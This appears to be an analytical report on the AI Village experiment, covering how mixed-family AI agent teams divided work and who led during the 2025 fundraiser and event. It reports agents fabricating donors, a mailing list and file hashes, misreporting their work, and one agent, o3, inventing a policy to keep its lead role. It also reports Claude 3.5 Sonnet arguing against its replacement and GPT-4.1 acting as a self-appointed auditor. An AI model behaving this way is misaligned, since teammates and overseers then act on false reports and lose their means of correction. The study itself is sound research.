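# Division of labor and leadership in AI agent teams that mix model families

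## How the AI Village works and how roles in it can be observed

The AI Village is an experiment in which AI agents built on models from competing developers share chat rooms and work on the same goals. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, a memory and a goal, so that it acts over hours or weeks instead of answering one question. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a name and a line of training. Most of the Village's agents belong to three families: Claude from Anthropic, GPT and the related o-series from OpenAI, and Gemini from Google. The Village has run on weekdays since the start of April 2025, and anyone can watch it on the project's website. Its goals have included raising money for charity, holding a live event and reducing global poverty.

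The AI Village mixes model families and leaves the agents to decide who does what. Such teams are worth watching because they differ from most of what companies now build. AI developers have begun to ship tools that let agents delegate to one another and grade one another's work, but Kozobarich points out in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) that these tools depend to some degree on all the agents coming from the same family.

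AI Digest, a project of Sage, runs the experiment. The Hindustan Times, in *Bot on earth?*, describes Sage as a UK-based non-profit directed by Adam Binksmith. The idea came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, who writes in *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025) that he took it to Sage in August 2024. According to Tekofsky, in *Season 1 Recap* (2025), he proposed a much bigger version, in which 100 agents would each have a computer and pursue their own goal in their own way, with everything streamed.

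Sage tried the format with four agents (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1), running them for about two hours a day. The launch post, Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* (2025), shows another departure from the proposal: all four agents shared one goal. This matters more for the study of roles than the number of agents, because a hundred agents who each had their own goal would have had little work to divide.

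The pilot then grew. Kokotajlo gave $100,000 in June 2025, when the project had three staff, and hoped it would run about eight hours a day. By June 2026, more than 15 agents were running four hours each weekday, at a cost of around $10,000 a month. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* (2026), a post the organizers wrote after 26 August, reports 27 agents on 27 different models in the main Village and 11 more in a side Village open to human visitors. Kozobarich also counts 27 agents and says they run eight hours a day.

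### One agent's loop

On a working day in May 2026, for example, the Village's server sends Claude Opus 4.7 a prompt, and Binksmith lists its contents in *How the AI Village works* (2026). The prompt starts with text by the organizers about the agent's situation, its tools and the current goal. The agent's memory, a long note that it wrote itself, comes next. The prompt ends with the latest chat messages from the other agents and the agent's own latest actions on its computer, along with the reasoning it produced when it took them.

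The agent replies by picking one tool from a menu. It might click at a pair of coordinates, type some text, run a command or post a message to the chat. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends it back in a new prompt, and the agent picks again.

A model can only take in so much text at once, so after about 40 actions the server prompts the agent to consolidate, which means writing down whatever it wants to keep before its recent context disappears. The server adds the new entry to the end of the existing memory, and a new session begins in which the agent has that memory but not the context from those 40 actions. When the memory grows past a maximum length, the agent has to rewrite it shorter. The organizers set a minimum length for these rewrites so that an agent can't delete most of its past at once. In AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), the record of a one-day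 goal, Gemini 3.1 Pro reports that it tried to cut roughly 13,500 characters to 4,000 and the server rejected the result because a rewrite needed at least 7,500.

An agent keeps its memory from one goal to the next for as long as it stays in the Village. If it suspects it has forgotten something, it can also ask a search tool about a range of dates. A separate model then reads the chat transcript for those days and answers.

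If a team agrees that one agent handles the Twitter account, that role lasts only as long as the agent keeps copying it into its memory. Binksmith says agents sometimes drop the fact that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. Agents may also break rules that are still in their memory. Claude Opus 4.7 sent the same peer feedback twice during a YouTube goal, although its memory held a rule against doing so, and it concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". Kozobarich describes how a conclusion can survive several rounds of memory compression while the doubts attached to it are lost. An agent may then treat a teammate's shaky report as settled because its own notes list it that way.

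The memory system has changed, which complicates comparisons across time. In *The AI Village* (2025), an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Binksmith said that, as he recalled, agents could add a line of memory after each chat message or computer session. This differs from writing one large note every 40 actions.

### What agents share and what they don't

Every agent reads the group chat of its room and has a Google Workspace account for writing and sharing documents. The organizers later gave each agent an account on the code-hosting site GitHub, in a shared organization where the agents now keep their projects. That organization holds a token for publishing websites with databases.

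Each agent has its own Linux machine, with its own files and logins. Tekofsky reports that the agents on the first team assumed for weeks that they were all using one computer, and discovered only on Day 35 that they each had their own.

Because the agents work on separate machines, a job tends to stay with whichever agent has the account or the file. The team's plan for Reddit ended when Reddit suspended o1 as a bot. Sharing an image was hard enough in spring 2025 that Tekofsky counts Gemini 2.5 Pro's workaround, a file-sharing site, as that agent's greatest achievement of the season. GitHub makes sharing code easier, but a shared repository also lets one agent break another's work.

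An agent's prompt contains what its teammates wrote in chat but not their screens, actions or reasoning. It therefore learns about their work mostly from their reports, and otherwise from what it looks up in shared documents or repositories. Because checking a report takes extra actions, some of what looks like trust between agents may come from this arrangement and not from the character of any model.

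The organizers also decide who talks to whom, and in 2026 they usually split the agents into two chat rooms. #best holds the most capable current model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model, and #rest holds everyone else. On 25 May 2026, #best consisted of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. In AI Digest's kickoff message of 8 June, Claude Opus 4.8 was in the room. Binksmith says the split lets the newest models interact without distraction from weaker ones. It also means that no agent in #best can side with another model from its own family, while older models from the same family share #rest.

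The organizers mostly leave the agents alone. They open each goal with a message and send perhaps one to four more during the week. Human visitors could write in the chat only during the first months. After the organizers found that agents overestimated how welcome their emails were, they began requiring agents to get their approval for any message to a stranger.

### Differences in scaffold between families

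The scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompt, tools and memory and carries out its actions. It is nearly the same for every agent in the Village, with a few exceptions that depend on the model's family.

Gemini agents get two extra instructions, which are to look up a button's coordinates with a helper tool before clicking it and to make no more than one tool call per reply. The organizers added these because Gemini agents kept getting both things wrong. In mid-2025, the scaffold was a modified version of Anthropic's demonstration software for computer use. Binksmith said then that all models except the Claude models could call the coordinate helper, because the Claude models clicked accurately without it, while at least the older models from other developers often missed. He thought Anthropic had trained for that skill specifically. So when a Claude agent did most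 of the hands-on work in 2025, its more accurate clicking may have been a reason, as may any disposition to take charge.

DeepSeek-V3.2, which joined late in 2025, can't process images. It works through a command line, with a script for reading and sending email, so it sometimes has to ask other agents to do tasks that need a graphical interface. This division of labor results from its scaffold.

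To test whether the scaffold holds the models back in general, the organizers added a second Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Over four months they noticed no major difference in competence between the two agents. This suggests that the usual scaffold does not greatly limit general ability, but the evidence consists of impressions of one model. A GPT or Gemini agent might still gain more from software made by its own developer. The organizers also did not compare how often the two agents led or followed.

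### Telling who plays which role

*Division of labor* means splitting a shared goal into parts that different agents carry out, as when the first team divided up the social media platforms and o1 got Reddit. *Duplication* means two or more agents doing the same work without having agreed to, so agents who agree to check each other's sums are not duplicating work. The same team duplicated work on its fundraising tracker.

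An agent has a *coordinating role* when it proposes or assigns work that others then act on. *Emergent leadership* is a coordinating role that nobody assigned and that arose from the agents' behavior. A *formal leader* has authority from a vote or from the organizers. *Deference* is accepting another agent's claim, plan or instruction without checking or contesting it. An agent that tests the weak part of a plan before going along with it has cooperated without deferring.

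By definition, an agent coordinates only if it assigns work and other agents act on the assignment. Many agents assign work that others don't act on. The organizers' post on the Hugging Face incident reports that some models appoint themselves leader, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 is currently the bossiest and GPT-5.6 Sol the least bossy. The post gives no count to support this ranking, and bossiness describes the messages an agent sends, not whether others act on them. An elected leader can also fail to coordinate if the other agents work on something else.

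An agent can lead a whole team to a bad result, so whether it led is a separate question from whether the work was good. The two are easy to confuse because people tend to reserve the word "leader" for someone who gets results.

The agents started blogs in November 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude Opus and Sonnet models each published a post on 27 November, while o3 had published nothing for ten days. Most of the Village's time seemed to be going elsewhere. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025), an account of a day in the Village, reports that the agents were ineffectively debugging the automated checks on poverty-etl, a code repository left over from an October goal and held under an o3 account. It describes the Village as "apparently following the leadership of o3".

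If o3 posted debugging tasks in the chat and the other agents picked them up, then o3 coordinated the work. If no vote or appointment gave it that role, this was emergent leadership, even though the debugging achieved little. But o3 may only have appeared to coordinate. Agents who each decide separately to fix a repository with failing checks can look, from a distance, just like a team under direction. Telling the two apart would require o3's messages and a record of what the other agents did after reading them.

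AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* (2026) contains about 123,000 chat messages and about 37,000 computer sessions. Each session is recorded with a stated goal and the name of the agent that ran it, so a researcher with access can compare a request with what followed. The dataset's documentation warns that agents, older ones especially, misreport what happened, and advises checking their accounts against the screenshots. An agent's announcement that it has finished a task a teammate gave it is therefore not enough to show that it did the task.

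### Limits of the evidence

Tekofsky, one of the organizers, calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment" in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026). It shows that a behavior can happen, but another run might have gone quite differently.

The biggest gap is that almost every model has only one running instance, with one memory. During a merchandise contest in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept logging interface errors in its memory and so came to treat its next misclick as another system bug. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh Gemini would have developed the same habit, but the Village has no second instance to test this. The same uncertainty applies to every role. An agent that often takes charge may do so because of its training, or because it took charge once by accident and its memory has described it as the coordinator ever since. Opus 4.5 is the only model with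 a second instance, but that instance also ran in different software, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of memory.

The teams also keep changing. AI Digest's public timeline shows that three of the four original agents left during the first goal: GPT-4o on 15 April 2025, o1 a day later and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April. The organizers have retired some agents because they couldn't use the tools or kept derailing the others, so the line-up at any date is partly the organizers' choice. They also change the scaffold, and they publish a dated log of those changes so that readers don't mistake the effects of a new prompt for a change in an agent's temperament.

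The AI Village has no control group. Nobody ran the same goal with an all-Claude team, or with one agent swapped for another. The organizers have rerun a few goals with a single agent, which gives some evidence of what the team added but not of who led it.

Claude models write the summaries of each goal that AI Digest publishes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them in 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing them by May 2026, in both cases with a notice that the text might contain inaccuracies. The dataset's documentation says that the models that wrote its summaries did not see inside the computer sessions, and that researchers should treat the summaries as secondary. Summaries written this way will tend to cover agents that talk a lot and leave out agents that work quietly, which is a problem for anyone using them to identify leaders.

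These summaries are also written by a Claude model about teams that include Claude agents. In the summary for the May 2026 memory goal, it calls a remark by Claude Opus 4.7 "the day's sharpest insight" and dismisses Gemini 2.5 Pro's report of an attack on its files as almost certainly an ordinary disk problem. Both judgments may well be right, the second because Gemini 2.5 Pro had a long record of blaming its environment for its own mistakes. But praise for a Claude agent in a Claude-written summary is weaker evidence than the same praise from a human observer, and the chat log is stronger evidence than either.

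## The first fundraiser, April to May 2025

The Village's first goal, in AI Digest's wording, was to "collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 started on 2 April 2025. By 9 May they had raised $1,984 towards their target of $7,000. Of this, $1,481 went to Helen Keller International for vitamin A supplements and $503 to the Malaria Consortium for preventive malaria drugs. On the last day the agents posted *🚨 Last Chance to Make a Difference! 🚨* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to give where it does the most good, and reported 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and nine for the Malaria Consortium. Agents in 2026 thought the fundraiser's total was $232 until AI Digest corrected them.

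Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part from start to finish. In mid-April, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o and o3 replaced o1. About a week later, Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team therefore went from two Claude and two OpenAI models to one Claude, two OpenAI and one Google model. Each newcomer had to learn the campaign from scratch. According to AI Digest's profile *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the agent rejected the idea of an upgrade, saying that the team had "established effective working relationships", but the organizers replaced it anyway.

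### Choosing a charity and opening a donation page

The agents chose their charity on the first day, after several of them had researched candidates separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced within minutes that it would create a document to collect candidates. o1 made a comparison spreadsheet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a Forbes list that ranks charities by private donations, headed by Feeding America, Good360 and St. Jude. GPT-4o favored the World Wildlife Fund. According to AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, the model then spent hours entering its teammates' email addresses one at a time to share a Google Doc, while the others picked a charity.

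The agents chose Helen Keller International because of an argument from GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the chat that the charity could save a life for about $3,500, and AI Digest's *o1* credits o1 with the same research. Binksmith says the agents deliberated a lot before choosing, while AI Digest describes a brief deliberation. Neither account mentions a vote or an agent that decided for the rest. The agents later adopted $3,500 as the target for each of their two charities, so the figure also seems to have set the size of the campaign.

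Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a page on the fundraising site JustGiving to take donations, also on the first day. Tekofsky reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to set up the same campaign in parallel and failed. While creating an account, it came to a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot". Viewers in the chat told it that clicking was its own decision. It tried several times and each time concluded that it could not complete the check.

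This was duplication, since there is no sign that the two had agreed to it. The chat was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only way to learn that its teammate was already doing the job. The second attempt doesn't seem to have been meant as a backup, which would have been defensible on a team whose members got stuck this often. Tekofsky writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally tried to do the same things as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was worse at them. The duplication did little harm, because the failed attempt used up only one agent's time and left no second page to split the donations.

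The episode is weaker evidence about the two models' abilities. Tekofsky says that "the upstanding Claudes", in the plural, refused to tick boxes of this kind, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have succeeded because the site didn't show it the checkbox or because somebody helped.

The agents opened a second page within two weeks. They explain on JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* that they added the charity because supporters in the European Union couldn't donate to the first page. The new page lists the fundraiser only as "Claude Sonnet", which fits both Claude agents. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised*, a later comparison with the 2026 fundraiser, confirms that Claude 3.7 Sonnet created the team's donation page, but it is less clear which agent opened the second one.

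### Dividing up the publicity

The agents divided their work most deliberately on social media, where o1 had Reddit and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran Twitter.

o1's plan was sensible. Many Reddit forums only let established users start a discussion, so it would first build up a reputation score, called karma, by commenting on other people's posts. It took five attempts to publish one comment, in which it thanked people in a thread that compared it favorably with another OpenAI model. Reddit suspended it before the plan could pay off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did try to help, and after a couple of false starts managed to email the organizers about the suspension. But o1 never produced a Reddit presence that its teammates could use.

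The other agents didn't keep strictly to the split. GPT-4o also tried for several days to get onto Reddit, but a network block stopped it each time. o1 tried to log in to a Twitter account until a security check shut it out. GPT-4.1 later took on creating a Twitter account and abandoned the task. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept a social media campaign going. Its account had 177 followers by 23 April, and on Day 35 it was posting as the panicking executives of a mosquito corporation whose business the malaria donations threatened. According to AI Digest's summary, these jokes got the campaign's best engagement. By the final day, Twitter had suspended the team's two accounts or the agents could no longer get into them.

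Work on the press release overlapped more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted one and then, from about Day 13, kept announcing that it had just finished it. It noticed the repetition and told the others, but kept doing it. o1 spent six days trying to email a press release with a PDF attached. It reported that when it tried to email the Swiss newspaper *Blick*, the subject line kept ending up in the recipient field. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did send out a press release. The agents may have started by dividing the labor, with one writing and another contacting the media. If so, the handover failed, and the agent that could operate the email program finished the job.

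The agents cooperated better on an "ask me anything" event on Twitter in mid-April, when at least three of them worked on different parts of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hosted the event, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plan and a document of questions and answers, and GPT-4o prepared a presentation about the charities and shared it for review. GPT-4o's last five recorded computer sessions, all on 14 April, have titles about preparing for the event, monitoring it and answering questions, though the titles show only what GPT-4o set out to do.

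Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes. It decided to thank donors by email because thanked donors tend to give again, but after writing the message, it made up an address to send it to. A human had to explain that debugging would not help.

### Images and files

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the first picture by having ChatGPT draw the four agents in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli, as a viewer had suggested. It used the result as its Twitter profile picture. When o3 arrived, it took over image-making, using ChatGPT and the design program Canva. It eventually got the images to its teammates after the team's recurring problems with file sharing. Tekofsky likens o3 to o1, which had also specialized mostly in a single task for the team. Unlike o1's task, o3's produced something it could hand over.

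Gemini 2.5 Pro joined for the last two weeks. It worked around a file-sharing problem by uploading a social media banner to LimeWire instead of Google Drive, which let other agents get the image. This was a real contribution, since most of what the agents wrote for each other on this campaign went unread. But it was a single contribution from an agent that was sending about 40 chat messages an hour, more than any other agent on the team.

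### Two opposite kinds of unhelpfulness

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same family, and the second directly replaced the first, yet they failed in nearly opposite ways.

GPT-4o kept pausing itself. The pauses lasted a few seconds at first, then a minute, and then on one day it paused for 12 hours as soon as the Village opened. The organizers never worked out why. AI Digest's profiles show the effect: GPT-4o was active for 18 hours in its 12 days, while o1 was active for 30 hours in 13. When awake, GPT-4o mostly accepted supporting jobs. It checked donation totals, and it spent days trying to set up a cryptocurrency wallet without getting past the screen for choosing a PIN. Its most substantial piece of work was a list of rewards for reaching fundraising milestones, from social media shout-outs at $500 to a virtual meeting at $2,500. According to its own memory, the team put these into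 a post for the Effective Altruism Forum, so at least one of its products found a use. (The machine-written part of the profile needs some caution. It has GPT-4o still at work on Day 190, months after it left.)

AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* describes the model as a self-appointed compliance officer that answered simple requests with long status reports about audits and protocols. Over its whole stay, which extended beyond the fundraiser, GPT-4.1 sent 46 messages an hour but started only 1.5 computer sessions an hour, while o1 sent 12 messages and started 4.7 sessions an hour. Tekofsky reports that GPT-4.1 also misreported what other agents were doing, dropped tasks it had taken on, and created many Google Docs that nobody used.

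The incorrect reports probably did more harm than the unused documents. An agent can ignore a document, but an error in the chat could lead it to repeat finished work or wait for work that nobody had started. A dropped task has a similar effect, because the other agents may not pick it up while they think someone is doing it. A silent teammate had disrupted the others less than GPT-4.1, which the organizers eventually prompted to go to sleep.

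### Many trackers for two numbers

The agents kept redoing the work of tracking donations, which should have been the easiest job of the campaign. Each JustGiving page displays its own total, so the team only had to add two numbers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written a donor tracking document by Day 8, and GPT-4o was checking the totals on JustGiving. After the first replacements, o3 set up a donation tracker in a spreadsheet, according to AI Digest's *o3*. GPT-4.1 was also updating spreadsheets and copying out donors' comments. By the end, the agents had also created extra sheets in case the main ones failed.

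Agents would set a Google Drive file so that anyone with the link could open it, but their teammates would still get a "page not found" error. GPT-4.1 tried one such link about 40 times over several days and logged each failure. An agent that couldn't open its teammate's tracker would naturally start another, but the teammate couldn't open that one either. The team kept diagnosing the sharing problem when it could have posted the totals in the chat.

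As a result, each agent had its own count. GPT-4o's last memory, from mid-April, starts from $355 and has a goal of $3,500. o1's last memory, from within a day or two of that, has $400 and a goal of $7,000. The early figures from outside the team differ too. Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment* reports $257 within a week, and Binksmith's launch post reports about $300.

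Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final memory, dated 23 April, is the most detailed, but its figures are inconsistent. It lists $1,451 for Helen Keller International and $253.17 for the Malaria Consortium, which makes about $1,704, but gives the combined total as $1,678. It also lists three supporters for the Malaria Consortium in one place and four in another. These inconsistencies remained even though four of the agent's last five computer sessions were for verifying donations or the donation pages. It started all four within 14 minutes, and three of their titles begin with "final".

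The team's trackers failed with less than three hours left on the last day. Nobody could open the coordination documents, and only o3 could see its spreadsheets. The agents posted everything in the chat instead, and o3 copied updates across by hand.

### Whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet led

Tekofsky calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet "unambiguously our top performer", and its work supports that judgment. It made the donation page, ran the Twitter account, hosted the question session, sent the press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. No other agent delivered nearly as much. It is harder to tell whether 3.7 Sonnet also coordinated the team.

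The amount raised is no help here. If o1's figure of $400 was current in mid-April, roughly $1,300 came in over the following week, and by 23 April the campaign had about 86 percent of its final total. But Helen Keller International had only 16 supporters by then, giving about $90 each on average, so a few large donations could account for most of the increase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes list some donors under the kind of invented animal name that visitors had in the Village chat, which suggests they gave because they were watching and not because any agent's outreach had reached them.

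Messages would be better evidence, and those on AI Digest's page for the fundraiser don't show Claude 3.7 Sonnet assigning any tasks. The page quotes two of its messages, one of which is a mosquito joke for Twitter. In the other, from the last day, it reports its own work to the team, saying that it has emailed one person about a donation offer and is now writing to another. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* describes it as drawn to coordination roles and often serving as the team's planner. But that judgment is machine-written and covers a stay of more than ten months, not just the fundraiser, and an agent can write plans without getting others to carry them out.

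The one hint that a teammate looked to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for direction is an email that o1 drafted to it on the first evening but never sent. In it, o1 asked for the address of the JustGiving page and for "any next steps needed". o1 evidently saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the owner of the page, and perhaps as the one who would know what should happen next.

o1 also claimed the coordinating role for itself. It told the chat that it was waiting for the two Claude agents to finish some research, and added: "Once they return with updates, I'll coordinate next steps and wrap this all up." It never did wrap it up. At another point Binksmith asked about the fundraising strategy, and o1 described three philanthropists and a family foundation that did not exist. When people doubted this, it replied that it wasn't free to confirm any names. A team that had followed o1's lead would have been planning around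 imaginary donors.

AI Digest also counts how often agents delegate work to each other. The chart on o1's profile includes only the seven agents of the fundraiser, so it probably covers this goal. A positive score means that an agent directed others more often than they directed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores −0.1 per hour. GPT-4.1 is lowest at −0.2, and o3 is highest at +0.4, or very roughly fifteen more requests made than received over the rest of the campaign. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 all score zero, the last two because they barely took part in delegation. Across o1's 355 chat messages, AI Digest counted one request to a teammate and one from a teammate. It counted none in either direction for GPT-4o.

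These numbers are small and depend on what counts as delegating. A suggestion to the whole room about who should take which platform might not be counted. Still, the numbers fit the rest of the record. For the first two weeks, the original four agents mostly announced what they were going to do and then did it, or tried to. They divided the work only when their announcements happened to differ, and otherwise duplicated it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet controlled the page and the account that the campaign ran on, so its teammates' images, question lists and reward schemes were useful largely to the extent that they reached it. This made it central without its having to give orders. On this evidence, it did most of the work but did not lead, at least in the sense of assigning work to others.

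In the second half, o3 is the better candidate for a coordinating role. It made more requests of its teammates than any other agent did, and they sometimes deferred to it too readily. On Day 34, o3 had marked some email drafts as locked. GPT-4.1 checked on them for half an hour and posted more than 40 nearly identical messages saying that o3 still had exclusive control and that it was pausing its own review. Locking a draft is a reasonable way to stop two agents from editing it at once, but GPT-4.1 apparently found nothing else to do while it waited. In the delegation chart on GPT-4.1's profile, which also includes agents who arrived for the next goal, o3's score is twice as high, at +0.8 per hour.

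## The first event, May to June 2025

After the fundraiser, the organizers let the agents choose their next goal. The agents wanted to write an interactive story together. The organizers hinted that this was a modest project for a team of leading models, so the agents added an event for 100 people, an idea from Twitter. On 15 May 2025, Binksmith posted the agreed goal, which is also the title of AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. On 18 June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear the story, "Resonance". AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* calls the gathering the first event ever organized by AI.

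The project began with the team that had finished the fundraiser: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers replaced GPT-4.1 with o4-mini on 22 May, and o4-mini with Claude Opus 4 a day later. For most of the project, the team therefore had two Claude models, one OpenAI model and one Google model.

### Dividing up the work

Each agent had a job within the first few hours. GPT-4.1 wrote the story in the chat, Sonnet turned it into Google Slides, and Gemini made pictures with an image generator called DeepAI. o3 made up a budget and began looking for a venue in the Bay Area. This split was cleaner than any in the fundraiser because the jobs were different and fitted together. AI Digest doesn't credit any agent with the split. It may have arisen as roles did in the fundraiser, with each agent announcing what it was about to do.

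Within a week, at least one agent had written down the roles. GPT-4.1's memory of 21 May, which AI Digest publishes, lists o3 as "Venue/logistics owner" and also puts it in charge of social media accounts and passwords. GPT-4.1 lists itself as auditor, keeper of the logs and enforcer of protocols, and no longer includes writing among its roles. In practice, it checked the accessibility of the team's social media posts once and posted the results about 15 times. Its memory also held a rule that publicity for the event must never mention AI. The rule had no effect after GPT-4.1 left, and the team later introduced itself to the event's host as "the AI team".

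The story suffered from losing its author. AI Digest's *o4-mini* describes how the newcomer asked everyone for their focus, next steps and blockers, then looked for the master draft, but there were only fragments spread over several documents. o4-mini still told people that the draft ran to 4,500 words, or 8,000 with all its branches, until Binksmith pointed out that it was making things up. The profile acknowledges that o4-mini, which had three active hours for the job, was right that the team needed somebody to pull the fragments together.

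Claude Opus 4 then wrote the story's second branch point, where the audience votes on what happens next. By then GPT-4.1, Sonnet, o4-mini and Opus had all worked on the text, much of it in a slide deck, where it is hard to see whether one branch leads properly to the next. The deck still had dead ends on the night of the event. An attendee suggested that the agents would have caught them if they had worked in plain text.

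### The venue

o3 owned the venue search, and over 26 days it sent one email to a venue. Sonnet sent three. Opus, which joined a week late, sent four.

The team sent only eight emails in 26 days, which is very little for an event meant to seat 100 people, but it also looked for venues in other ways. o3 searched the website of San Francisco's parks department and found a hall with 280 seats, which required an application 30 days ahead. The agents approached public libraries, a recreation center and event floors in office towers, but ran into permits, requirements for charitable status and deadlines that had already passed. Sonnet, relying on a budget that o3 had made up, got as far as negotiating with one venue before it learned that the price started at $7,500.

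The agents then looked for free rooms. Opus proposed the Oakland public library, which had a suitable room but closed at 5:30 pm on Saturdays, and the agents planned to start at 7 pm. The library didn't answer their emails, so Opus concluded that somebody would have to call.

None of the agents could speak or hear, and they handled this differently. Opus recognized that it couldn't make the call. Sonnet asked the organizers to do it. o3 told the team that it had a phone and would make the calls for everyone. A visitor then pointed out that the library took bookings online, which made the call unnecessary. The agents still kept trying to open accounts with phone services in case they needed to call other venues. Gemini was still trying to get into one of these services days before the event, when the team had no venue left to call.

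A little over a week before the event, the organizers told the agents to stop looking for venues, pick a public park and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 immediately picked Dolores Park. This was a good choice, and it was the only part of the venue job that o3 completed.

### The mailing list that never existed

Once the place was settled, Sonnet made a sign-up form and started tweeting about the event. o3 then told the team about a 93-person mailing list that did not exist. It also referred to its "personal alumni slack", an equally imaginary chat group for former classmates or colleagues.

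In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky suggests how o3 comes to believe such things. When o3 lacks a piece of information, it tends to fill in a plausible placeholder. Later, when it shortens its memory, it may keep the placeholder and drop the note that it was made up. When the organizers gave o3 an empty memory and asked it to open a Twitter account, it got stuck and proposed an invented name and password. Because the memory was empty, this test suggests that the habit comes from the model rather than from this instance's history, but it doesn't show that the 93 names began as a placeholder. Tekofsky reports that no other agent has this habit, though she gives no figures.

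o3 next instructed Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as a request to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". This probably did as much harm as the original invention. Until then, the list had been a claim in the chat that a failed search might have discredited. Now there was a file with a convincing name and nothing in it, which looks very much like a list that somebody has lost.

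All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the list. o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there. Such a hash is computed from a file's contents, so quoting one normally implies that you have the file. Several visitors told the agents the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. On 13 June, Binksmith told them that their sign-up form had not lost any responses either. He thought one of them had hallucinated the loss and "then you all recorded it to your memory".

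(The dates are slightly uncertain. AI Digest's timeline, which a Claude model wrote, has the agents discussing the list on 3 June, while the organizers' recap puts the whole affair after the choice of the park, around 10 June. The recap fits better with a four-day search and with the date of Binksmith's message.)

Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from addresses in its own mailbox, but found only those of the agents themselves and the Village's help desk. Sonnet made a similar list that also included three venues, and o3 later added some local media outlets. After four days, the agents accepted that the original list had never existed.

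Two days before the event, the team believed that nobody had confirmed. Opus then opened the sign-up form and found eight responses from real people.

### How the error stayed alive

Each day the agents searched, they added notes about the list to their memories, which strengthened the belief behind the search, while a visitor's correction was only a single message. In *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, Tekofsky sees the same imbalance in Gemini's notes on interface errors, with dozens of logged failures against one line of correction from a human.

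The error spread from o3's memory to those of the other three agents because, according to AI Digest, they tended to take o3's statements at face value and write them down as facts. Kozobarich considers this the particular danger of hallucinations in a group, since other agents can record a false claim and then base decisions on it. The group then also loses its best way of noticing the error. An agent that doubted the list could see three others searching for it and take this as independent evidence, although everything they knew about the list came from o3.

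The failed searches should have been taken as evidence that the list didn't exist. They probably carried less weight than they would in an ordinary office, because during the fundraiser these agents had struggled to open spreadsheets that did exist.

### Why o3 could direct the team

The delegation chart on o4-mini's profile covers exactly the six agents that worked on this project. o3 ranks highest at +0.9 requests per hour, followed by o4-mini at +0.4, GPT-4.1 at −0.1, Gemini at −0.2 and the two Claude agents at −0.4 each. o3 had scored +0.4 in the fundraiser, so its coordinating role had grown.

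AI Digest's figures suggest that o3 got the other agents to do what it wanted by asking often, rather than by winning them over with its confident manner. Over o3's whole stay in the Village, its teammates agreed to 96 percent of its requests and, in AI Digest's judgment, followed through on 71 percent of them. For Sonnet's requests, the figures were 100 percent and 79 percent. The agents agreed to practically everything, whoever asked. But the figures cover 192 requests by o3 and only 24 by Sonnet, although Sonnet was active for about 50 percent more hours, so o3 asked about twelve times as often per hour.

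These figures cover many months besides the event, but they suggest how an agent can direct a team without being good at the job. If teammates agree to nearly any request, the agent that asks most often will direct the most work, regardless of its competence. The Claude agents' willingness to help made them good teammates in most respects, but it also meant that o3's mistakes used up their time as well as its own.

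The agents voted once, at the urging of visitors, on whether o3 should remain "ops lead". Opus voted against o3, Sonnet voted for it, and Gemini missed the vote because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay on by default. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, describes o3 as inventing, "or perhaps hallucinating", a policy that broke the tie in its own favor. o3 gave up the position only after a poll of viewers went against it.

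The two Claude agents had split, so it would be too strong to say that Claude models generally deferred to o3, even in this one project. Opus was willing to vote against o3 when asked for its opinion. It had also joined the search for o3's mailing list.

### Gemini's pictures

Gemini's pictures had the opposite fate. They existed, the team needed them, and none of them reached the final slides.

Gemini had made what the organizers considered by far the best art of the project. It first tried to share an image by pasting it into the chat as base64, which writes a file as a long string of letters and digits. This could have worked, but the chat cut the string off. Gemini then emailed one image to all its teammates, who received it but ignored it. Gemini didn't send the others or ask about the first, and it seems to have forgotten it had made them. The organizers recovered the art from Gemini's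 hard drive after the event.

Meanwhile, Opus was drawing its own pictures. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4*, Opus made a hexagon to illustrate one of the story's choices because Gemini's browser kept crashing. This was a sensible way to cover for a teammate, but it left the team using crude shapes while Gemini had better pictures on its machine.

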